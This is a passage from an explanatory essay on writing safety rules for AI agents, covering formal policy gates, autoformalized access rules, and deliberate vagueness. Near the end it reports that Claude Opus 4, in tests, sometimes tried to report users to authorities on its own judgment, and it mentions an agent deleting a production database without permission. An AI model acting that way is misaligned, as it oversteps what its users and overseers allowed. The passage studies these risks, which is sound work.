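The first rule is easy to state and check, but a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it, even though that could kill the patient. Narrow specifications therefore avoid the problem of defining harm only if people can list the harms that matter. The framework allows several specifications at once, or a probability for each. This helps if people disagree about a definition, but the framework still can't cover a harm that nobody has thought of.

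The general version was still a research goal in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models that an agent can both learn and verify as a "vision", and cites evidence only for separate parts of it, such as ways to measure the error in a learned model.

Work on formalizing narrow rules for agents is much further along. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks each action an agent proposes against a policy that people have reviewed. Lean proofs support the gate's decisions, but the guarantee depends on the formal policy and the data the gate trusts. If a policy allows refunds only for returned goods and the database wrongly lists an item as returned, the gate will allow the refund.

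Someone still has to write the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions into access rules. Software rejects rules that are contradictory or have no effect, but another language model judges whether their meaning is right.

People can do some of this checking if they get a good summary. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave participants a precise description of the requests a policy allows. Accuracy on the hardest part of a task about reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93%. Such a summary makes an unwanted permission easier to spot, but only for someone who knows which permissions the company wants.

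### When vagueness is deliberate

A rule may also be vague on purpose. As Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic wants its models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules", so that they can use good judgement in new situations. Legislators do something similar when they require "reasonable care" without listing every careless act. Vague wording can also help people agree on a law when they couldn't agree on its details.

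Precise rules can leave out necessary exceptions, which is a good reason not to turn every principle into one. A ban on discussing poisons would be easy to check, but it would stop a model from helping a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. A model that understands why the restriction exists can make an exception that the rule's authors forgot.

But legal systems have appeals, precedents and records of what lawmakers intended, which keep judges' decisions fairly consistent. He and colleagues argue that vague rules are riskier for AI because training has no comparable safeguards. They point to Claude Opus 4, which in Anthropic's tests sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral acts. A principle about reducing risks to humanity could encourage this, though the researchers acknowledge they can't establish the cause.

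A precise rule makes most sense where people can state in advance what must never happen and a mistake would be hard to undo. An agent shouldn't have to judge whether it may delete a production database without permission. Judgement is more useful in conversation, where situations vary too much to list and a person can often correct a bad answer.

Even then, rule writers can state which decisions they have left open and give examples of good and bad choices. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a deliberate gap from an oversight. For example, the Model Spec does not specify whether to suggest safer forms of self-defence, which could be deliberate or an oversight.
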